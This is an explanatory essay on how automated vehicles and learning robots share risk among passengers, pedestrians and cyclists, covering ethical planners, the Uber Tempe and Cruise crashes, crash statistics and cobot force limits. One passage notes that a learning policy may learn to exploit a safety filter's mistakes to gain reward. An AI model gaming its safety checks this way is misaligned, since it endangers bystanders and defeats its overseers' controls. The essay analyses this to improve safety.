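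The worst-off term, J_M, ignores probability. Suppose one path carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm of 0.9 and another a 1-in-10 chance of a harm of 0.3. J_M favours the second, even though its risk is more than 30 times as high. The exponent γ reduces the influence of milder injuries. With γ at 5, a harm of 0.3 counts as about 0.002 and a harm of 0.9 as 0.59. J_M should often favour pedestrians and cyclists, since they have no vehicle to protect them.

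Taking responsibility into account can work against pedestrians. Geisslinger and colleagues worry that pedestrians will step in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop, and they want to discourage this. Their planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a predicted collision lies outside a person's area, that person may count as responsible. Motor vehicles always bear a small responsibility because their mass makes them dangerous, and a vehicle that could run into the one ahead is responsible for that risk.

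Suppose the cyclist has broken a rule and the planner sets her responsibility at 0.5, so only half her risk counts towards the total. Path A now counts as 0.001 + 0.0045 = 0.0055 and B as 0.004 + 0.0025 = 0.0065. A planner minimising the total would switch from B to A, and the cyclist's actual risk would rise from 0.005 to 0.009. Any responsibility above 0.25 would cause the switch. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software will struggle to tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger, and they leave the size of the reduction to future research.

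This calculation divides J_R by the number of road users, as in J_B, although the printed formula omits the division. With two road users, a planner that used the printed formula would lower its total-risk cost by endangering anyone whose responsibility was above 0.5.

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the algorithm. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise them as objecting that some of the principles have been taken out of context and may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The objection about conflict is clearly right, as B and C show. Geisslinger and colleagues had argued that no single principle is enough, which is a good reason to combine several, but the weights then determine the outcome of every conflict. The objection about context has some force for the worst-off principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues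 trace to John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions of a society, and it isn't obvious that a rule for those should also govern how a car overtakes.

### What the planners did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally. For comparison, they ran a "selfish" planner that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Since most risks were close to zero, they compared the 100 highest for each group of road users.

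Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The vehicle faced about as much risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced considerably less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the vehicle because a collision would hurt them more.

The results are less encouraging for the accidents that actually happened in the simulations, where total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. Inaccurate risk predictions would be a serious weakness, since the planner uses its predictions to decide whom to protect.

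The simulations did not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users followed fixed courses and did not react to the vehicle. In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich, where the planner was developed, reported that the planner had been validated only in simulation (TUM, 2023). The university planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

Tolksdorf and colleagues consider that two road users may not be equally able to predict each other, which the Munich planner does not account for. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its sensors may track him perfectly while he does not know it is there. They therefore calculate the risk of each possible collision twice, once from each road user's perspective. Their claim that the Munich planner also ignores differences in severity seems too strong, because its harm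 formula gives the cyclist and the passengers very different values.

Their planner can minimise any of three costs:

- the egoistic cost, J_e, based on the vehicle's own risk from the others;
- the altruistic cost, J_a, based on the others' risk from the vehicle;
- the collective cost, J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2.

They ran it in 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on an American highway. They simulated each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two, varying how uncertain the other road users were about the vehicle's movements.

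Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the vehicle's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk cost of each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. It gave up very little progress, and at the T-junctions both planners travelled about 52 metres per run.

The altruistic planner had the worst overall results. It exposed its own vehicle to much more risk but did not consistently make other road users much safer than the collective planner did. At the T-junctions, its average distance from the nearest vehicle was 3.6 to 4.0 metres, shorter than the egoistic planner's 4.1 metres. A planner that ignores its own passengers is therefore not necessarily good for bystanders.

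The other vehicles in these simulations did not react either, and the researchers set their uncertainty by hand. Their planner also assumes that the vehicle it controls does not affect the risks between other road users. If that vehicle forced a bus to brake and a van hit the bus from behind, the planner would not count that collision. Neither team's harm model accounts for how many people are in a vehicle, so a full bus counts the same as one with only a driver.

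### Who should bear more of the risk

The weights may depend on what passengers will accept. In 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported a "social dilemma" in surveys about unavoidable crashes. People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. Geisslinger warns that this gives manufacturers a reason to favour passengers. Cars designed this way would keep away from lorries, even when that put cyclists on the other side at greater risk.

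The dilemma may not extend to ordinary driving. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how vehicles should distribute everyday risks, and found that the dilemma disappeared in every country. Most participants considered how severe an accident would be as well as how likely it was. In all eight countries, they gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify.

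This weakens the commercial case for a planner that puts its passengers first. People may accept a slightly higher risk to protect a stranger, even if they would refuse to die for one. But survey respondents take on no risk by saying so, and a buyer comparing two cars might still choose the one advertised as safest for its passengers.

The weights can also come directly from public preferences. Geisslinger later took them from an experiment in which users judged traffic situations. Paulo and Kirchmair also give the public a large role in their book on self-driving cars (reviewed by Hölzer, 2025, in *Enter Technico*), writing that "we the people have to decide" whom to save. A majority could still choose weights that favor people who ride in cars more often than they walk near them.

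Germany's 2017 ethics code limits such choices. The fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates who drafted it spent ten months on the subject, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. In unavoidable accidents, the code forbids those who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved. A pedestrian on the pavement is clearly not involved, but a cyclist in traffic is harder to place. It is also unclear whether a rule about sacrifice applies to small probabilities of harm. If it does, it would count against path A when B is available, because A makes the passenger safer by putting the cyclist in more danger.

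In 2020, a European Commission expert group treated such dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group also demanded that vulnerable road users have a similar level of protection to others. Their planner comes closer to that standard than the selfish one but doesn't meet it, because pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks in the simulations.

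Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argues that the treatment of a person's risk should depend on how vulnerable they are, whether they took on the risk voluntarily and whether they consented to it. He discusses a Google patent in which a car between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car, because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, though nobody had agreed to the change. Goodall thinks the public might accept this if the company explained and justified it.

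The harm formula already covers vulnerability, but neither planner accounts for consent. To include it, a designer could give the cyclist's risk a larger weight than the passenger's. Suppose the car has a fourth path, D, with a risk of 0.007 for the passenger and 0.003 for the cyclist. Its total of 0.010 is higher than B's 0.009, so a planner that weights both people's risks equally still picks B. If the cyclist's risk has more than 1.5 times the weight of the passenger's, the planner picks D. Weighting people in this way also avoids levelling down, because C can never beat B as long as both weights are above zero.

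It is harder to decide how much extra weight consent deserves. The passenger has agreed to some risk in return for a journey, but perhaps not to unlimited risk. Goodall quotes seven questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that help with this, including whether the people exposed benefit from the risk, whether they have a say in it and whether the decision-maker gains from exposing them. The answers favour giving the cyclist more protection, but don't determine how much more.

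A vehicle can also lower total risk while making bystanders less safe. Suppose a human driver would have passed the cyclist with a risk of 0.008 to himself and 0.003 to her. Replacing him with a planner that takes path B cuts the total risk from 0.011 to 0.009 but raises hers to 0.005. Koopman and Widen therefore treat limiting the transfer of risk onto vulnerable people as a separate requirement from lowering overall risk.

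### Using a planner to restrain a learning robot

These planners choose among paths whose risks they have already predicted, and never explore by taking a path to find out what would happen.

Another Google patent that Goodall discusses comes closer to exploration. A car waiting behind a truck cannot see the traffic light, but it could move into the next lane for a better view. This could cause a collision, so the planner has to weigh the value of the information against the risk. In the patent's example, hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road carries a penalty of 100,000 points and has a probability of 0.001 per cent, which gives an expected penalty of 1. Interfering with a planned right turn carries a penalty of 50. On these figures, interfering with the turn is as bad as a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Goodall stresses that the numbers are only examples.

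Designers can also build the principles into a learning agent's training. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the total-risk, equality and worst-off terms as a cost limited by a safety budget. Their reward, described above, deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. They trained the agent in a simulator on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested it on 75 new ones. The table shows average risks, with ranges across three budgets.

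| Cost used in training | Risk to own vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Own risk only | 0.025–0.044 | 0.099–0.157 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.029–0.031 | 0.071–0.099 |

Counting only the vehicle's own risk already greatly reduced the risk to others, and counting everyone's risk reduced it further. The results varied widely between scenarios, so the difference between the last two rows is less certain than their difference from the first. In a simpler version of the agent without a memory of recent events, counting everyone's risk left others at higher risk than counting only the vehicle's own, under all three budgets.

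How much self-protection helps others probably depends on what the vehicle might hit. A crash with another car endangers the occupants of both vehicles, so avoiding it protects both groups. Hitting a pedestrian barely changes the vehicle's speed, so under the harm formula its passengers would suffer little harm. A cost function that counts only harm to passengers therefore gives the agent little reason to avoid hitting pedestrians.

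Li and Okhrin's agent drove in simulation for about 42 hours (1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second) and had to take risks there to learn from them. During training, the risk calculation took the next movements of pedestrians and cyclists from recordings and added some random noise, so its estimates of where they would go were fairly accurate. A robot learning on a real street would have to predict those movements.

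If a robot does learn on the street, a planner could filter its paths. The learning policy generates a path, the planner calculates everyone's risk, and the robot follows the path only if those risks are acceptable. The delivery firm could set a much lower maximum risk for pedestrians than for the robot or an engineer who has agreed to take part in trials. If the policy generated a path that squeezed between two people, the planner could reject it before anyone got hurt. The planner would also leave a record of the predicted risks, which Goodall considers an advantage of risk management because investigators can trace why a vehicle acted as it did.

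The filter would be least reliable for the manoeuvres the robot most needs to learn about. Its predictions come from ordinary traffic, and neither team's simulations included people who react to the vehicle. If the robot can't predict whether someone will step aside, the filter probably can't either.

A learning policy may also learn to exploit the filter's mistakes, much as Gao and colleagues' agents favored actions whose cost they had underestimated. If the filter wrongly allows some gaps and the robot gets more reward by using them, training will reinforce their use.

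A limit on each path also doesn't stop small risks from adding up. If the robot has a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting the newsagent each time it passes his door, it has a 63 per cent chance of hitting him at least once in 1,000 trips. The firm would need a separate limit on the total risk the robot may impose at that doorway over a month or a year.

The exception for situations without a valid path causes another difficulty. A policy could drive the robot into a crowd so fast that every path exceeds the maximum, and the planner would then allow the least bad one. To prevent this, the filter would have to check that each path leaves a safe way out, much as Wendl and colleagues' algorithm checks that its cautious fallback can still take over.

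The uncertainty setting in Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner could be useful here. In one merging scenario, the vehicle sped up into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well. Otherwise, it slowed down and joined behind them, where there was more room. An exploring robot is hard to predict because it keeps trying new things, so the firm could start training with this setting high and lower it as the robot's behaviour settled. The robot would then leave people the most room early in training, when it is most likely to make mistakes.

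## Testing automated vehicles on public roads

Companies usually test automated vehicles in stages, exposing more people at each one. According to TRL's *StreetWise* (2019), a public summary of the safety case for FiveAI's London trial, the British company checked software updates in simulation and against replays of real drives, then on a test track. It then drove on public roads, first without passengers and later with them. Some American companies have gone further and removed the test driver.

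| Stage | Who can be hurt | Who can stop the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | The engineer running the program |
| Closed track | The test driver and track staff | The test driver |
| Public road with a test driver | The test driver, any passengers and everyone nearby | The test driver, sometimes warned by a second person on board |
| Public road without a test driver | Any passengers and everyone nearby | Mainly the software, since remote staff may connect too late |

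The third stage brings in bystanders, and the fourth removes the person best placed to protect them.

### Learning on the road and learning from recordings

In 2018, the British company Wayve published *Learning to Drive in a Day*, about a car that explored in the strict sense, changing its policy as it drove. A safety driver was on board to catch its mistakes, and the car's reward was the distance it covered before the driver took over. The car learned to follow a lane within a handful of runs.

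In 2026, fleets usually drive with a fixed version of the software and record what happens. Engineers use the recordings to train a later version, which they test and then install in the fleet. Uber already worked in much this way in 2018, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash. Uber's test Volvos all ran the same software, and its engineers regularly reviewed video from the cars.

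A company that puts a fixed policy on the road is in a sense exploring, because it does so partly to learn how the policy behaves, even though the car itself doesn't enter a gap in traffic just to see what happens. Engineers can examine each new policy before anyone encounters it on the street, but a flaw they miss goes out in every car and stays until the next update.

### Suppressed braking in Tempe

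On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with a test driver behind the wheel. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
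| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 44 | Planned to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | 43 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | 39 | Hit her |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not identify that she was crossing. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its test drivers to watch for them.

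Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it worried that the car would brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The test driver could also take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

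A false alarm can injure the test driver or cause a car behind to hit the test vehicle. Uber's records for the previous 18 months listed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the totals do not show how many followed needless braking. The pause therefore gave some protection to people in and behind the car, but it also delayed the response to real hazards, which endangered people in the car's path, who had to rely on the test driver.

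NTSB investigators accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous. This is much harder to defend than the pause, because by then hard braking could only help the pedestrian.

Removing the pause alone would not have helped her much, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the build-up of braking from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit and the same maximum braking, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

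The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfectly working sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

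### The test driver as a safeguard

The test driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of the car coming out of a bend.

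But her inattention was foreseeable. Watching a machine that usually works is dull, and people tend to stop paying attention, an effect called automation complacency. Uber banned phones and had a camera facing the driver, but it rarely checked the recordings. When it reviewed videos between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 test drivers breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

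Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars in the autumn of 2017, after a tablet simplified the job of recording unusual events. Using one person per car let the company put more cars on the road and collect more test data for its staff costs, but it left only one person in each car to watch for pedestrians. The woman in the driver's seat was responsible for preventing the crash but was less at risk from it than the pedestrian, and she was unhurt.

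Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber put the second person back in the car and added a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the pause and let the car brake to soften an unavoidable impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at the new maximum speed of 25 mph.

### Pulling over in San Francisco

The robotaxi company Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, had already removed its test drivers when one of its cars was involved in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A woman was crossing the street against the signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

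The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her. She did, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph. The Cruise software had calculated paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide.

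The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. Cruise publicly called the collision unavoidable. But the engineering consultancy Exponent, which wrote one of the two reports, found that the car would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent also judged that a human driver could not have reacted that fast.

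The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact and was pulling the car over out of traffic. The car travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph with the woman trapped underneath. It stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

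Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. A bystander called the emergency services, and as far as Koopman could establish, neither Cruise nor its contractors called them.

Pulling over benefits drivers stuck behind a stopped car and anyone who might run into it. It also helps Cruise, which had attracted heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked streets. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design, though he has no record of the decision. For someone under the car, any movement could be disastrous. He recommends that after a collision, a car should wait for remote staff and not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear.

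Waiting would shift some risk back to other drivers, who might hit the stationary car. But they would usually have a chance to see it and brake, while a woman trapped under the car could not get out of its way.

### What Cruise disclosed

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the other report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The firm found that more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video of the whole event and waited for questions. Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly, and Cruise staff did not mention the dragging. San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies did see the full video and discuss the dragging with Cruise.

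Cruise showed journalists a shorter video that left out the dragging. It also omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator, as Koopman notes, and included it only in the third, on 2 November.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. That finding deserves some caution, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also pointed out that the firm's report omits GM's internal discussions.

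The omissions mattered to people who were not involved in the crash, because regulators could hardly act on a fault they did not know about. Until Cruise corrected the pullover manoeuvre, any pedestrian trapped under one of its cars could have faced the same danger. Its driverless cars stayed on California's roads until 24 October, when the state suspended its permits, and the company recalled 950 vehicles in November.

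### Test drivers hurt by hard braking

A car that brakes at the first sign of danger avoids Uber's mistake but can hurt the people inside. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 among test drivers for Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Zoox, owned by Amazon. It based the count on injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Most of the reported injuries involved sudden braking or swerving, and they included whiplash and sprains.

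Richman (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that one Waymo vehicle braked so hard for children in its path that its test driver missed 175 days of work. If the children were in danger, the braking moved harm from bystanders to a participant. Most people would probably accept this, since the driver was a paid adult in a seat and the children had no protection. But the driver was still seriously harmed, and a count of collisions would not include that harm.

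Other injuries came from braking that protected nobody. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) describes braking for no clear reason and Zoox cars stopping for road debris that did not exist. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles driven. The published totals combine two companies and omit each company's mileage, so readers cannot calculate an injury rate from them.

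Needless braking can also harm people outside the vehicle. In 2024, US regulators opened an investigation after motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly (The Washington Times, 2024). A motorcyclist has much less protection than the test driver and has not taken a job in the trial. A developer who makes the brakes more sensitive may reduce the risk to a pedestrian ahead but increase it for a motorcyclist behind.

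Better perception could help everyone involved, because a car that rarely mistakes a shadow for a child can brake hard when it detects a child. Until perception is that reliable, lower speeds make braking for false alarms less forceful and real collisions less severe. They also make testing take longer, and may limit the data the developer can collect from faster roads.

### Crash rates for different road users

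Waymo has by far the most evidence on driverless safety. In 2025, its researchers published a comparison of 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent in Waymo's cars, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were each 82 per cent less frequent. These results are strong evidence against the idea that Waymo protects its passengers by endangering people outside the car. But they come from the company itself and cover only trips without a test driver, so they exclude the injuries in TechCrunch's investigation.

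Independent researchers at IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, also reached a favourable conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Automated fleets report even slight bumps that human drivers would never mention, so the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes met that standard, including 89 that involved Waymo vehicles.

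This makes the comparison fairer, but the rules may not treat everyone equally. The researchers counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but generally excluded crashes in which someone complained of pain and then left. Hitting a pedestrian may not trigger an airbag, and the Volvo's airbags did not deploy when it killed the woman in Tempe. The researchers would certainly have counted a death, but they might have excluded a crash after which a pedestrian went home with a sore hip.

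More recently, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period, so there was about one such crash every 1.3 million miles. Many of the crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The count does not separate pedestrians from people in cars, and it includes no crash rate for human drivers for comparison.

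A lower total can hide a rise for one group. Here are some invented figures:

| People injured per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 12 | 6 |
| Cyclists | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 58 |

Total injuries fall by 42 per cent, while injuries to cyclists rise by half. A similar pattern could arise if robotaxis often stopped in cycle lanes. Futurism reported on a cyclist's lawsuit alleging that a Waymo stopped illegally in her lane and its passenger opened a door, throwing her into a second Waymo. A human taxi driver might have told the passenger to wait. There is no sign in Waymo's own figures that such cases have outweighed its other improvements for cyclists, but a newer company could not cite Waymo's record as evidence of its own safety.

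Robotaxis also sometimes travel without passengers. The Cruise car in San Francisco was empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so a fleet can injure fewer people in total than human drivers do even if it is just as dangerous to pedestrians.

A small fleet's injury record is very weak evidence of the risk it poses to cyclists. At the human rate in the table, a fleet that drove 10 million miles would injure 0.8 cyclists on average and would have a 45 per cent chance of injuring none. Its operator could then truthfully report a perfect record with cyclists, even though the fleet was no safer than a human driver.

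Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, argues that it is too early to say whether automated vehicles as a class are safer. That seems too sceptical about Waymo's record on ordinary injury crashes, but it is reasonable for other fleets. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. The estimate is based on only about 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. If just 22 per cent of those crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, the rate of such crashes would be one every 259,000 miles, and most or all of the gap could disappear. The estimate is a reason to ask for better data, but it doesn't show that the cars are worse than human drivers or whom they endanger.

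### Customers as supervisors

Tesla also sells ordinary car owners driving software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the customer must watch the road and take over if it makes a mistake. This is much of the job that Uber paid its test driver to do.

Uber's test driver stopped watching the road even though she had completed a three-week training course, including practice on a closed track, and had driven the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode. A customer usually has no such training, and no supervisor reviews video of the drive afterwards. A camera can sound an alert when the customer looks away, much like the system Uber added after the crash, but it cannot make the customer understand what the software is about to do.

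Customers who test automated cars may be more careful than employees in some ways, because they are risking their own cars and often their own families. But that gives them a stronger reason to avoid hitting lorries than to avoid hitting pedestrians. Customers accept the risk in exchange for an easier drive, and the company can learn from the mistakes, but people on the pavement may not know that the car beside them is running unfinished software.

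### British safety cases

In Britain, an organisation running a trial must prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it has identified the risks and controlled them. The aim is to make those risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which generally means taking a precaution unless the money and time it would take are grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. This test gives more weight to the safety of the people exposed than to the developer's money and time.

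Uber's choices in Tempe would have been hard to defend under this test. It had previously put a second person in each car, so that precaution was clearly practicable. Keeping Volvo's emergency braking switched on was harder, but Uber made it possible after the crash by changing the frequency of its own radars and working with Volvo to decide which system's braking command would take priority.

FiveAI's London trial kept the car's standard safety features working and put a test engineer beside the safety driver. Speed limits on the route did not exceed 30 mph, and assessors studied police records of past collisions there. The company could ground the whole fleet after an incident, a step Cruise chose not to take. But TRL called the safety driver the "primary mitigation" for risks during automated driving, so the trial relied on human attention much as Uber had.

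The public summary also lists the trial's key risks, including passengers getting in and out, injuries to occupants and passengers falling ill. People outside the vehicle appear mainly as the source of "unsafe acts by other road users". A general entry for "incidents" could include hitting a pedestrian, and the full safety case had to identify who might be affected by each hazard. But an ALARP argument covers only the risks its writers thought to include, and they will find it easier to imagine a passenger falling ill than a stranger trapped under the car.

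Britain's trial process gives outsiders some chance to notice gaps in a safety case. TRL's *Assuring the safety of connected and automated vehicle trials* tells organisations to consult local authorities, emergency services and insurers before a trial, and to publish a shortened safety case. Landowners and highway authorities give permission, while residents along the route can mainly just read the published version. NTSB found that Arizona had no safety-focused approval process during Uber's testing there, and recommended that the state require developers to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators.

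## Robots that learn and work near people

A car should never touch a pedestrian, but a robot arm that hands parts to a factory worker will sometimes bump into her, so engineers have to decide how hard the bump may be. For factory robots, they set a maximum force and pressure for each part of the worker's body. The robot may not exceed these limits, no matter how much it produces. Robots that learn to move through crowds are usually only penalized for getting too close to people, and those that learn on the job depend largely on the judgement of a nearby operator.

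### How hard a robot may press

Collaborative robots, or cobots, share a workspace with people, whereas traditional industrial robots work behind fences. The main safety guidance for cobots has been ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. One of its four safeguarding methods, power and force limiting, lets a robot touch a worker if the contact stays below the limits for that part of the body. According to Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, these limits mark the onset of pain at 29 places on the body.

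The force limits depend on whether the body part is trapped. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, distinguishes a hand trapped against a bench from an upper arm that the robot pushes aside. For a trapped body part, the 2016 specification allows up to 110 newtons on the abdomen, 140 on the hand and 220 on the thigh. A 14 kg weight resting on the hand would exert about 140 newtons. The limit doubles for a brief blow to any of these parts, but Fraunhofer IFF notes that the specification does not allow impacts to the head or neck.

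In a project for DGUV, Germany's social accident insurance body, researchers in Mainz pressed a small plunger with rounded edges against 29 points on the bodies of 100 people, measuring the pain threshold three times at each point. These measurements supplied pressure limits for trapped body parts, but *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls most of the specification's limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. Researchers in Magdeburg later tested impacts on volunteers, stopping at the pain threshold or the first sign of swelling or bruising, according to Design World.

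The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, now contains force and pressure limits itself. But according to ISO (2025), the standard does not cover service robots, consumer products, or hazards "when the public or non-working adults have access". Meeting these limits in a factory therefore does not show that a cobot is safe in a shop.

There are good reasons for the exclusion. A worker can learn where a robot arm will move, but a passer-by may not know. An arm at the height of an adult's chest could hit a child in the face. A push too gentle to hurt most people could make a frail person fall and break a hip. Measuring children's pain thresholds to set a limit for them would also be hard to justify.

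ISO has a separate standard for personal-care robots, ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers some hazards to domestic animals and property as well as to people. Balancing robots need different rules because cutting the power stops a fixed arm but can make a two-legged robot fall on someone beside it. ISO 25785-1 covers balancing robots in industry, so it is a poor guide to how shoppers should be protected from a humanoid robot.

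Force limits also slow the robot down. If the body part behaves like a spring, the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(m × k)

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part and m is the effective mass, which combines the masses of the robot and the body part. Inmotion's *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits* gives a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen and 150 for the skull. With a limit of 220 newtons for a brief blow to the abdomen and an effective mass of 8 kg, the robot could move at 0.78 metres per second, a slow walking pace. If a limit suitable for children were half as high, the speed would halve too. A job that consisted mostly of moving things would take almost twice as long, unless the robot could speed up when nobody was within reach.

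### A reward for crossing a crowd

Robots that travel among pedestrians often learn in simulation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, used a reward from earlier work that has remained popular:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot reaches its goal | 1 |
| The robot hits a person | −0.25 |
| The robot comes within 0.2 metres of a person, at distance d | −0.1 + d/2 per time step |
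| Anything else | 0 |

Standing still at a comfortable distance earns nothing, so Knox and colleagues' indifference point, where going and staying have equal expected reward, is an 80 per cent chance of a collision (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0). A robot that could only go or stay would go even with a 79 per cent chance of hitting someone. Under this reward, it could collide once every three quarters of a route and still do no worse than by standing still.

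However, a robot can usually wait, and the reward discourages it from doing so. Chen and colleagues discounted future rewards, so for a robot with a preferred speed of 1 metre per second, the reward for reaching the goal shrinks by a tenth with every second of delay. Suppose the robot could take a gap and arrive in 5 seconds, with some risk of hitting a person after 2 seconds, or wait and arrive safely in 7. After discounting, reaching the goal is worth 0.59 if the robot takes the gap and 0.48 if it waits, and a collision carries a penalty of 0.20. The robot's average reward is therefore higher if it takes the gap to save two seconds, as long as the chance of hitting the person is below about 14 per cent.

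The robots did much better than this in testing. Chen and colleagues ran each method through 500 simulated crossings in which the people could see and react to the robot. ORCA follows hand-written rules for avoiding others, and the other three methods learned from the reward.

| Method | Crossings with a collision | Time spent within 0.2 m of someone | Travel time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
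| ORCA | 0% | 0% | 12.29 s | 0.284 |
| CADRL | 3% | 10% | 10.82 s | 0.291 |
| LSTM-RL | 2% | 5% | 11.29 s | 0.299 |
| LM-SARL, the new method | 0% | 3% | 10.59 s | 0.334 |

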